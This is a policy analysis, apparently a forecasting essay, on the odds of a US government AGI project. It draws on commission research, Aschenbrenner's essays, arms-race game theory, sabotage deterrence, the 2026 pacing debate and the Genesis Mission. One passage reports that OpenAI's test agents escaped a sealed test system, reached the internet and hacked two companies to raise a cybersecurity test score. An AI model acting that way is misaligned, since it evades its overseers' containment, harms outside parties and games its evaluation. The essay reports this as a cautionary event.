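Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks, and gave it a broad mandate. By two of Tama's three predictors it should have done badly, but it has the highest score in his data, an irony that Loch Johnson, the third reviewer, noticed. Tama argues that the size of the attack, the commissioners' unity and their long campaign for their proposals made up for the disadvantages.

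He contrasts it with an earlier inquiry into the same attacks by the House and Senate intelligence committees. Some of their members published harsh dissents, and the proposals attracted little public support. The commission's five Republicans and five Democrats reported unanimously in July 2004. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, recalled that he and others had chosen not to write minority opinions because these would weaken the report. Both inquiries followed the same crisis, so their different outcomes are decent evidence that a panel's conduct matters. The comparison is imperfect because the commission also had more time, reported in an election year and could build on the committees' work.

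The commission's main proposals were an intelligence director and a counterterrorism center, and Congress created both later that year. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first, but strong public support overcame their resistance. The commissioners continued as a private group, the Public Discourse Project, and published report cards on what the government had and had not done.

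Hastedt traces the idea of an intelligence director back at least to a 1971 government report. Tama finds that most commission recommendations have been proposed before, and that a respected panel's contribution is to give them bipartisan cover. Similarly, the AGI program was a Silicon Valley idea before the USCC endorsed it.

Congress created the post but, according to Johnson, denied the director meaningful authority over the agencies' budgets and staff because the Defense Department feared that a strong civilian director would neglect support for military operations. Tama replies that the director has still helped the agencies to share information and cooperate. Both accounts can be right. A Congress under pressure to act can satisfy the public by creating an office, then protect existing departments in the details of the law, which get far less attention.

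An AGI law could easily go the same way. Congress might name a national director for AGI but leave the money and the computers with the Defense and Energy departments. That would count as partial adoption under Tama's method, but it would be a Government AGI project only if the director or someone else in government had the money and authority to direct an effort to build AGI.

### Crises that change little

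A commission that follows a crisis can still fail. After the 1967 Detroit riots, President Johnson appointed a panel led by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois. Its report blamed white racism for conditions in the ghettos and sold more than two million copies, but it produced no significant change in policy. The panel on the 2008 financial crisis adopted its report along party lines, according to a Just Security review of congressional commissions. *Governing after Crisis* points out that governments can get through a crisis without changing much, because rules, budgets and interest groups are deeply rooted.

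Tama accepts this, saying in his reply to the reviewers that crises make reform possible but do not guarantee it. However, his data include a crisis only if the president or Congress responded by creating a commission, and governments may be more likely to create one when they are already inclined to act. The chance that an AI disaster would lead to a large federal program is therefore lower than the adoption rate for crisis commissions, since the government might not create a commission, or the commission might recommend something else.

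### Objections to the scores

Johnson's main complaint is about the impact scores. Each panel's score drew on two to twenty interviews, with a median of six, which he thought too few to inspire much confidence. He compared the Bremer commission on terrorism, which scored 3.08, with the Aspin-Brown review of intelligence, which scored 2.78. By Tama's own account, the government had adopted none of the Bremer commission's principal recommendations after a year and a half. Johnson credited the Aspin-Brown review with quiet but useful changes, including the consolidation of satellite surveillance and the publication of the total intelligence budget.

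Johnson worked for Aspin on that review, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the arithmetic supports him. The two panels' scores differ by 0.30 points. If a score is the average of six ratings, one person answering four instead of two moves it by 0.33, which is enough to reverse the order, so a difference that small means nothing. The gap between the 9/11 Commission's 4.61 and the median of 2.95 is much too large for one generous rater to explain.

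Tama replied, in Holsti and colleagues, that interviews were the right tool for detecting quiet changes because the officials he asked would have known what a commission did behind the scenes. That answers the worry that he had missed invisible effects, but it doesn't explain the small number of interviews or the Bremer score. Bremer's panel may have shaped officials' thinking without changing any law, or its members may have overstated its influence. For forecasting whether a program will be created, the record of adoption is a safer measure than interviews.

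Hastedt objected to a different case, the Iraq Study Group of 2006. President Bush rejected its main proposals, yet Tama credits it with influence because Barack Obama based his plan for ending the war on the group's report. Senior officials from Obama's campaign confirmed this to Tama in interviews. The example is fair, but it uses a very broad definition of success. If a report rejected by one president can still succeed under a later one, almost no recommendation has failed for good, so a forecaster has to set a deadline before the question can be answered.

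The deepest disagreement is over whether a commission's advice must be implemented, or only adopted, for the commission to count as a success. Tama counts a commission as successful if it gets a law or policy adopted, whether or not the policy works or agencies carry it out. Dahl thought this standard was rather low but accepted it. Tama defends it on the grounds that most commissions disband long before anyone can implement their advice, and that it is remarkable for a panel with no power to persuade Congress to act. He says his conclusions differ from Zegart's because she required implementation and because she studied a decade without a major intelligence crisis.

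His defense makes sense if the aim is to judge commissions. A forecaster wants to know whether a working program will exist, so the steps after adoption matter whoever is responsible for them. Hastedt cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which grew out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations and was, when he wrote in 2012, "virtually invisible" under two presidents. He suspects that changes to organizations have more trouble after adoption than changes to budgets or personnel. The AGI program would need both a new organization and a new budget, so an adoption rate overstates its chances of becoming real.

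### Why the USCC is not in the data

Tama counts only temporary panels, so neither his scores nor the adoption rates include the USCC, which is a standing body. The Congressional Research Service also defines congressional commissions as temporary.

Congress created the USCC, its mandate is broad, and no AI crisis preceded its 2024 report, which puts it on the weaker side of all three of Tama's predictors. Its unanimous vote is the one clear point in its favor. But the USCC is a standing panel, so its success rate could be higher or lower than that of the most similar temporary commissions in Tama's data. Its members are still in office when a crisis comes, and they can revise an old proposal to suit it. They also know the relevant committees well because they brief Congress every year.

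However, a plan can become a focal point only if it stands out from the rest. The 9/11 Commission delivered a single, widely awaited report, whereas each of the USCC's yearly lists competes for attention with earlier ones. We can't tell from Tama's data which of these effects is stronger. To find out, someone would have to record what Congress did with each of the hundreds of proposals the USCC has made since its founding.

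## The view that the AI race will bring a government project anyway

Some forecasters expect a government project whatever Congress does with the USCC's advice. They argue that if AI comes to decide wars, no president will leave it to private companies, even one who has never read the 2024 report. If they are right, the record of past commissions is a poor guide to the odds, and how fast AI improves and how close China seems to be matter far more.

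### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, spread this idea through his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, published five months before the USCC's report. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He also thinks such a project is the best of several bad options, but he calls his main claim descriptive.

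He expects AI models to keep improving in large jumps, and more scientists, executives and officials to conclude after each one that AGI is near. Physicists went through a similar change of mind about the atomic bomb. He then expects a frightening demonstration to alarm people, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems or helps a novice make a biological weapon. In his scenario, officials decide that a startup cannot be in charge of such a technology. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

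Aschenbrenner thinks the government will respond late and clumsily, then move very fast, as it did in the pandemic. In late February 2020 few officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started slowly, with more than two years between Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt and the full-scale effort.

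Aschenbrenner considers regulation but rejects it. He thinks Chinese spies would steal a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and that the company could not stop them without the intelligence agencies. He also objects to a chief executive controlling what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. And he worries that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do most AI research, a period he calls an "intelligence explosion". Someone might then have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months for safety while intelligence reports warned that China had stolen the last model. He compares this to fighting a war, and doubts that safety standards drafted over several years would be much use. He isn't confident that a government would handle it well either.

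He thinks the project might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, and he does not insist on nationalization. Because he allows for so many forms, his prediction is easy to claim as correct. A large defense contract to buy one AI company's existing models would not be a Government AGI project, though some readers might count it as one.

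### How his dates have held up

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Shocking jumps in ability; AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | Happened |
| No date | First terrifying demonstration | Arguably happened in July 2026 |
| 2026–27 | A somber Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | Alarm in the industry, much less in the White House |
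| 2027–28 | AI agents widely automate software engineering and other office work | Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project is under way | Companies remain separate and privately funded |
| 2028–29 | Intelligence explosion | Not yet due |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

His predictions have held up better on the technology than on the politics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The closest thing to a terrifying demonstration came on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other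 companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

Washington did not change course as Aschenbrenner described. Eight weeks later, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called President Trump "all gas, no brakes" on AI and thought it almost unimaginable that federal regulation would be agreed on that year. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction despite urgent warnings from the industry.

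This is weak evidence against the idea that one shock sets off a rapid response, because a break-in at two software companies did not affect most voters, while Covid filled hospitals. Aschenbrenner's window for the project also runs to the end of 2028. But so far, large gains in ability and a real scare have not produced a government project.

### The first-mover argument

The USCC commissioners gave a simpler reason for a project. Early in 2025 Michael Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be "the first mover". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken conceded there were risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead than about light regulation.

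Moving first matters only if the lead lasts. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped end that monopoly. An AI lead could last longer if the first system were so good at AI research that nobody could catch up. If AI spreads the way electricity did, the country that uses it most widely may gain more than the country that builds it first. The first-mover argument is therefore much stronger for superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task) than for the AGI that the USCC asked for.

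Officials can also respond to a rival's lead that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The warnings helped justify a large buildup, although the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. A forecast therefore depends more on whether American leaders believe China is racing toward AGI than on whether it is.

In November 2026, Amodei restated the premise that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He used it to argue against a pause in AI development, then proposed rules for private companies rather than a state program. People can accept the first-mover argument without having to support a government project, as long as American companies seem likely to build AI first.

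### Private money and government stakes

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to supply trillions of dollars, but companies are now supplying money on that scale themselves. Major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Projections for 2026 are close to $600 billion in the United States and more than $1 trillion worldwide. One investment manager expects about $7.5 trillion of additional spending worldwide from 2026 through 2030.

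The American figure for 2026 is about six times the $100 billion a year that a program on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would cost today. A legislator could reasonably ask what another $100 billion would buy. The comparison somewhat understates what a government project could add, since much of the private money pays for data centers that serve customers, while nearly all of a state project's budget could go toward building AGI. Even so, a lack of private money is no longer a good reason for a government project.

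This objection does not apply to Aschenbrenner's other reasons. A company with $100 billion is as attractive to spies as one with $1 billion, and its wealth does not determine who should command a superintelligence. But a government worried about spying and control has cheaper options than building AGI itself. It can buy the companies' products, inspect their work or take part ownership.

The Trump administration has already done the last of these in other industries. The Congressional Research Service lists $8.9 billion of equity in the chipmaker Intel, $2 billion across nine quantum computing companies, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that can give its holder a veto over major decisions. Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export chips. President Trump has reportedly also discussed government stakes in AI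 companies, but no details were public by July 2026.

A Senate bill, S. 4825, goes much further. It would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund, which would pay out to citizens as it grew. The government would get votes and board seats. Government directors with half the votes could steer a company trying to build AGI, so this comes closer to a Government AGI project than a minority stake in a chipmaker does. It would still fall short, because the bill gives the companies no money for research and its purpose is to spread wealth. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

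Some people who have no interest in winning an AI race also want public ownership. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the American left should try to expropriate the AI companies, which he regards as dangerous, and rules out rescuing their owners. A crash might also lead to public ownership. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the nineteenth-century canal and railway manias and the dot-com bubble, all of which ended badly for investors. If AI companies ran out of money, a rescue in return for shares could put the government in charge of a laboratory faster than any new program.

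China's government, the rival in the first-mover argument, also works partly by investing in companies. One study found that 71 percent of the Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture funding got the government money first. In 2026, Britain set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups. Public money in AI is becoming normal, but it mostly goes into companies that governments don't run.

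### Why a state race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the racers' own assumptions but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent and would have reason to attack data centers or chip plants before the project finished. China might not attack if it did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If China held back because it thought it would win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. Tight security could stop rivals from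 stealing the research to keep up, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers' assumptions are right. The leader gains a decisive advantage only if the technology improves very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would catch up. Sudden improvement also leaves the least time to test whether methods of control still work. If control does hold, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country has over its rivals. Although the project is meant to defend democracy, this would make a coup easier.

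Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

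If the other side holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspections would not have to be very reliable to keep both sides out of a race.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which they put at 2. If it were 9, p would have to exceed one half. If it were 10 or more, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. People who want an AGI project tend to think winning would be worth a great deal, so they would reject a value of 2.

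Katzke and Futerman hope inspections will work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Such a project is also harder to identify because companies are building very large data centers for commercial reasons, and satellite images don't show what the computers inside are training.

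Even if they are right, governments can still race. In another of their examples, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the government thinks China building superintelligence would be as bad as a catastrophe, it will build. A treaty with inspections would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

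### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead of trust. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), criticizes the USCC's proposal by name as a bid for monopoly. They imagine the project as a desert compound full of chips and staffed by top researchers, a large fraction of them Chinese nationals. They argue that satellites could easily find it and that China would not wait passively for the result.

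A state that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, or have hackers covertly sabotage a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Burying the center would not keep out insiders or hackers, and it could make construction take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

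Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. Each side knows that the other can disable its project, so neither gains by trying to pull far ahead. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would respond to a rival's project, and to build data centers far from cities. They reject a voluntary halt because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check compliance. Katzke and Futerman disagree with them and think inspections could work.

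Their argument has a gap as a prediction that there will be no government project. They write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way, and a private superintelligence would threaten China as much as a public one. If the threat of sabotage does not deter Anthropic or Google, it is not obvious why it would deter the Energy Department. A state project would look more hostile, but Aschenbrenner uses the same threat to argue for government control, because he thinks companies cannot defend their data centers against a foreign power.

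Three recent publications give officials who dislike the idea of a government project respectable reasons to refuse one, though they don't make a project impossible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which she thinks is misdirecting AI policy.

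### The 2026 debate on pacing

Most of the political pressure from inside the industry in 2026 was for slowing AI companies down. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported it the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relayed a count that put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

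The letter counts against a crash program, because a state project would have to recruit from these companies, and many of their best-known researchers signed the request for a way to slow AI development. However, the signatories also said that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. A single national project would end the competition between American companies, which is one of Aschenbrenner's arguments for it, but not the competition with China.

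Amodei's proposals became more specific over the year. In June, he published a policy essay alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic on testing advanced models. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call.

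In November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside tests and audits. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures favor regulating private companies over a state project, since a government that can stop a dangerous training run has less need to own the laboratory. They could also make a later takeover easier, because the government would by then have people who understood how the companies worked.

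David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The charge has some basis, since established companies can usually afford audits more easily than new ones. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also pleaded for strict limits the same day.

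Sacks's opposition makes regulation less likely, but it doesn't make a state project more likely. He suspects the big AI companies of using government to protect themselves, so he would find it awkward to give them a national program to run. But the same administration bought part of Intel, so it has no general objection to the government intervening in industry.

Democrats take over the House and Senate in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a law on AI, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Stanton expects a cool response from the White House. An AGI project would need money from that Congress and a president willing to spend it. Many voters in the midterms were unhappy about AI, so the new majority has little reason to begin by paying for a faster race. Strong evidence that China was about to build AGI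 first could change that quickly, because it would make even Amodei's case for a slower pace harder to defend.

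## Whether the 2024 recommendation has already been partly adopted

In the two years after the commission reported, Congress told the Pentagon to study AGI, and President Trump launched a national AI program that his order compares with the Manhattan Project. Officials also gained a say over when companies release their strongest models. A supporter of the 2024 recommendation could call any of these partial adoption, while a sceptic could reply that none of them sets out to build AGI. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, so it helps to settle those first.

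### Five levels of adoption

The lightest form of adoption is a study or a committee, which costs little and commits nobody to anything. Authorizing a program to build AGI is a bigger step. Dedicated yearly funding goes further, because a program with its own line in the spending laws does not have to take money from other programs. The next level is an organization with staff, a director and the stated aim of building AGI. The highest level is spending on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programs, about $100 billion a year today.

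The levels could be reached in a different order. To count as a Government AGI project, a program would need both public money and a publicly directed organization that aims at AGI.

Whether the 2024 recommendation has been partly adopted depends largely on whether a program to use AI in science counts as a program to build AGI. The main candidate is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

| Level of adoption | AGI, December 2026 | If AI for science counts |
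|---|---|---|
| Study or committee | In law since December 2025 | Passed |
| Authorization | None public | An executive order rather than a law |
| Dedicated yearly funding | None public | $1.2 billion request for 2027; House unwilling by mid-2026 |
| Organization with that stated aim | None public | The Genesis Mission |
| Wartime or Apollo scale | None | About 5 percent of one year's spending, at most |

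### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would have the Secretary of Defense set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by the following April (U.S. Senate, 2025). House and Senate negotiators put a similar body into the 2026 NDAA under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the enactment date as 18 December 2025 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

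The committee's duties still concern AGI. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), it must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to such systems, whether humans could still override them, and whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together, and its members include the vice chiefs of the services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

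This mandate does not require the Pentagon to build AGI. Its closest match to the commission's request is an assessment of the broad resources the department needs for AI, which someone could later use to support a budget request.

Even as a study, the committee may achieve little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. Its members might meet three or four times before their report is due. Busy officials could send subordinates, who would write something that satisfies the law and leave the hard disagreements for later. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether the committee had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of a public record is only weak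 evidence of neglect. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few legislators would improve the committee's chances. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

In June 2026 another legislator, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, proposed that the Pentagon study the commission's idea directly. His amendment to the next year's defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) would have the Pentagon's AI office "assess the value" of a centralized, highly secure, Pentagon-led project to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the chain of command, the project's size and location, the people and resources it would need, and how to protect it from Chinese spies. The commissioners had left several of these questions open in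 2024.

Harrigan's text defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition is easier to meet than the commission's, which covers every cognitive domain. It may be too easy, since people could already argue about whether the best models of late 2026 meet it.

Harrigan's amendment has been offered but is not necessarily in the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the chambers still had to agree on a single text. If the final bill includes Harrigan's language, the Pentagon will study whether to have an AGI project, at least two years after the commissioners urged Congress to fund one.

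### The Genesis Mission

The best candidate for partial adoption is the Genesis Mission, which the president created by executive order in November 2025, a year after the commission's report. Tech Policy Press quoted the order's description of it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In the Department of Energy's launch announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to the Apollo program.

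The order calls for a single AI platform built on the government's scientific datasets. Scientists would use it to train foundation models, large models adaptable to many tasks, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department also plans to connect supercomputers and automated laboratories to the platform. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, counted 26 challenges that the platform is supposed to help solve, including fusion energy, forecasting water supply and digitizing old nuclear records.

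Some of this looks like what the commissioners wanted. The mission has a director, Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, who told a House committee, "We just have to act like our life depends on it," according to FedScoop. It also involves the leading AI companies. Within a month of the order, the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, according to IFP.

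The commissioners wanted Congress to give AI companies large multiyear contracts, but in the Genesis consortium the companies mostly help the government. They offer it computing power, access to models and expertise, and in return benefit from the department's data, expertise and facilities. Some members also win research awards, but these are far smaller than the contracts the commissioners had in mind.

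The commission's report is also unlikely to have led to the mission. The department presented the mission as building on an earlier Trump order on AI and on the administration's AI Action Plan. The Biden administration had proposed its own AI program for the department, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, which never got past planning. Officials in both administrations wanted a program of this kind, so one of the administrations would probably have tried it even if the USCC had not written about AGI.

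### How much of the money is new

The order set no budget, and it came while federal agencies were making massive cuts to research, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. Funding announcements began two weeks later.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for AI in science. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) attributes the money to that year's tax and spending law and to other appropriations. AIP, a physics organization that follows science policy, reported that most of it went to the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory got $30 million for a consortium to build AI models for science, and four laboratories shared $40 million for a cloud service to host models and data. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*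 (2026), published in March, invited teams from laboratories, companies and universities to compete for the money.

IFP traced both sums and found that most of the money comes from the department's regular yearly appropriations, which already paid for research at the Office of Science, or from funds that the laboratories direct themselves. The rest comes from the 2025 law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian work on AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. If all $265 million went into the two announcements, it would cover about 43 percent of their combined $613 million. Congress passed the law four months before the president created the Genesis Mission, so it was funding AI in science generally rather than that program specifically.

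The awards are small compared with what AI companies spend on a leading model. Teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, or for $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July the department selected 278 projects. If the total stayed at $293 million, at most 28 of them could have received the larger award, even if every team got the minimum for its category.

The biggest figure is also the hardest to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, including research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement does not separate new money from existing budgets or say over what period agencies will spend it. If the total includes the value of existing datasets and laboratories, actual spending is less than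 the total. The figure probably also includes the awards that the department made that day, so adding the announcements together would count those awards twice.

Even if all $5 billion were new and agencies spent it in one year, it would be about 5 percent of a year's spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Spread over three years, like the larger research awards, it would be less than 2 percent a year.

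The same month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. These include computing credits, access to models, cloud services and scientific expertise as well as direct funding, and the department did not break down the total. Credits with a list price of $10 million can cost a cloud company much less than that to provide. The contributions may still be useful to scientists, who otherwise might not get access to the best models, but they aren't public money, and Congress has no control over whether they continue.

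| Announcement | Amount | Mainly | New public money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Awards to national laboratories | A minority, from the 2025 law |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Competition among research teams | Mostly existing science budgets |
| 2027 budget request | $1.2 billion | Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | Yes, if Congress agrees |
| July 2026, federal | Over $5 billion | Awards, datasets and facilities from 15 or more agencies | Unknown |
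| July 2026, partners | Over $800 million | Credits, model access, expertise and some cash | No |

The budget request is the best test of whether Congress itself wants the program. President Trump's 2027 budget did not request money for the Genesis Mission by name, but it requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and build supercomputers for it. Before the July awards, IFP reported that the House had signaled it would not include the extra money and that the Senate was still deliberating. If Congress grants it, the Genesis Mission will have dedicated yearly funding, which many presidential initiatives fail to get, but the money would still be for AI in science and for quantum computing.

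### One goal or twenty-six

IFP's main objection to the order's comparison is that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". The number has also varied. The March competition listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. The White House announcement in July described 18 across government, including childhood cancer, veterans' health and analysis of old telescope data. IFP found that the department had drawn most of its challenges from research already under way at its 17 national laboratories.

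The Manhattan Project also had many sites and tried several ways of making bomb material at once. But it had a single test of success, and managers could drop anything that didn't help build the weapon. Nobody can drop the water forecasts on the grounds that they don't contribute to fusion energy.

There is a political reason for the long list. IFP points out that choosing a handful of priorities would help some laboratories more than others, and that members of Congress might oppose a program that did nothing for their own state. Amy Zegart's observation that legislators like to win projects for their districts seemed to favor an AGI program, but it also helps explain why a narrow program is hard to keep narrow. An AGI project that depended on yearly votes in Congress would face similar pressure to put a little money in many places.

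IFP recommends that Congress keep the Genesis Mission but give it fewer goals with measurable results, and then more money. It also questions whether the department should compete with industry, since companies spend much more on computing and already lead in scientific AI models. It thinks the government may do better by coordinating, or by taking on the risks that companies avoid.

### Whether AI for science is AGI

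The case for counting the Genesis Mission as partial adoption is stronger than its list of challenges suggests. A system that could form hypotheses, run experiments and draw conclusions in every science would be able to do a large part of human intellectual work. The Argonne consortium aims to build "self-improving" models that work across several fields, and self-improvement is central to most predictions of how AGI will arrive. If doubling the productivity of science requires very general systems, the Genesis Mission could gradually become a program to build them.

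The July announcement, though, does not mention AGI. It describes tools for particular jobs, such as detecting disease earlier in veterans or designing large metal castings for weapons. According to IFP, many of the challenges need specialized models because ordinary language models are not enough. Specialized models can be extremely good at one task without being general.

The Genesis Mission resembles what China calls "general AI" more closely than it resembles the AGI project that the commissioners asked Congress to fund in order to beat China. A March 2026 paper by the USCC's staff distinguishes the two ideas. AGI is about rivaling human cognition, while general AI refers to broadly capable systems that serve development goals, such as higher manufacturing productivity, and that developers tailor to particular industries. The Genesis Mission also has a productivity goal and a list of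 sectors, though the match is loose because it focuses more on science than on factories.

The stated aim is therefore a reason not to count the Genesis Mission as adoption. Jordan Tama's looser test accepts partial adoption, and its two-year limit for the AGI recommendation passed on 19 November 2026. A researcher who applied his rules could reasonably code the Genesis Mission as partial adoption, because it is a national AI program with industry partners and an explicit comparison with the Manhattan Project. Another could code the recommendation as a failure. If his data include outcomes like this as successes, his adoption rates overstate the chance that a government will build what a commission asked for.

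### Federal control over private models

During 2026 the administration also took on a power that the commissioners had not requested. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the main events and concludes that they amount to a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

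On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies and another executive order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

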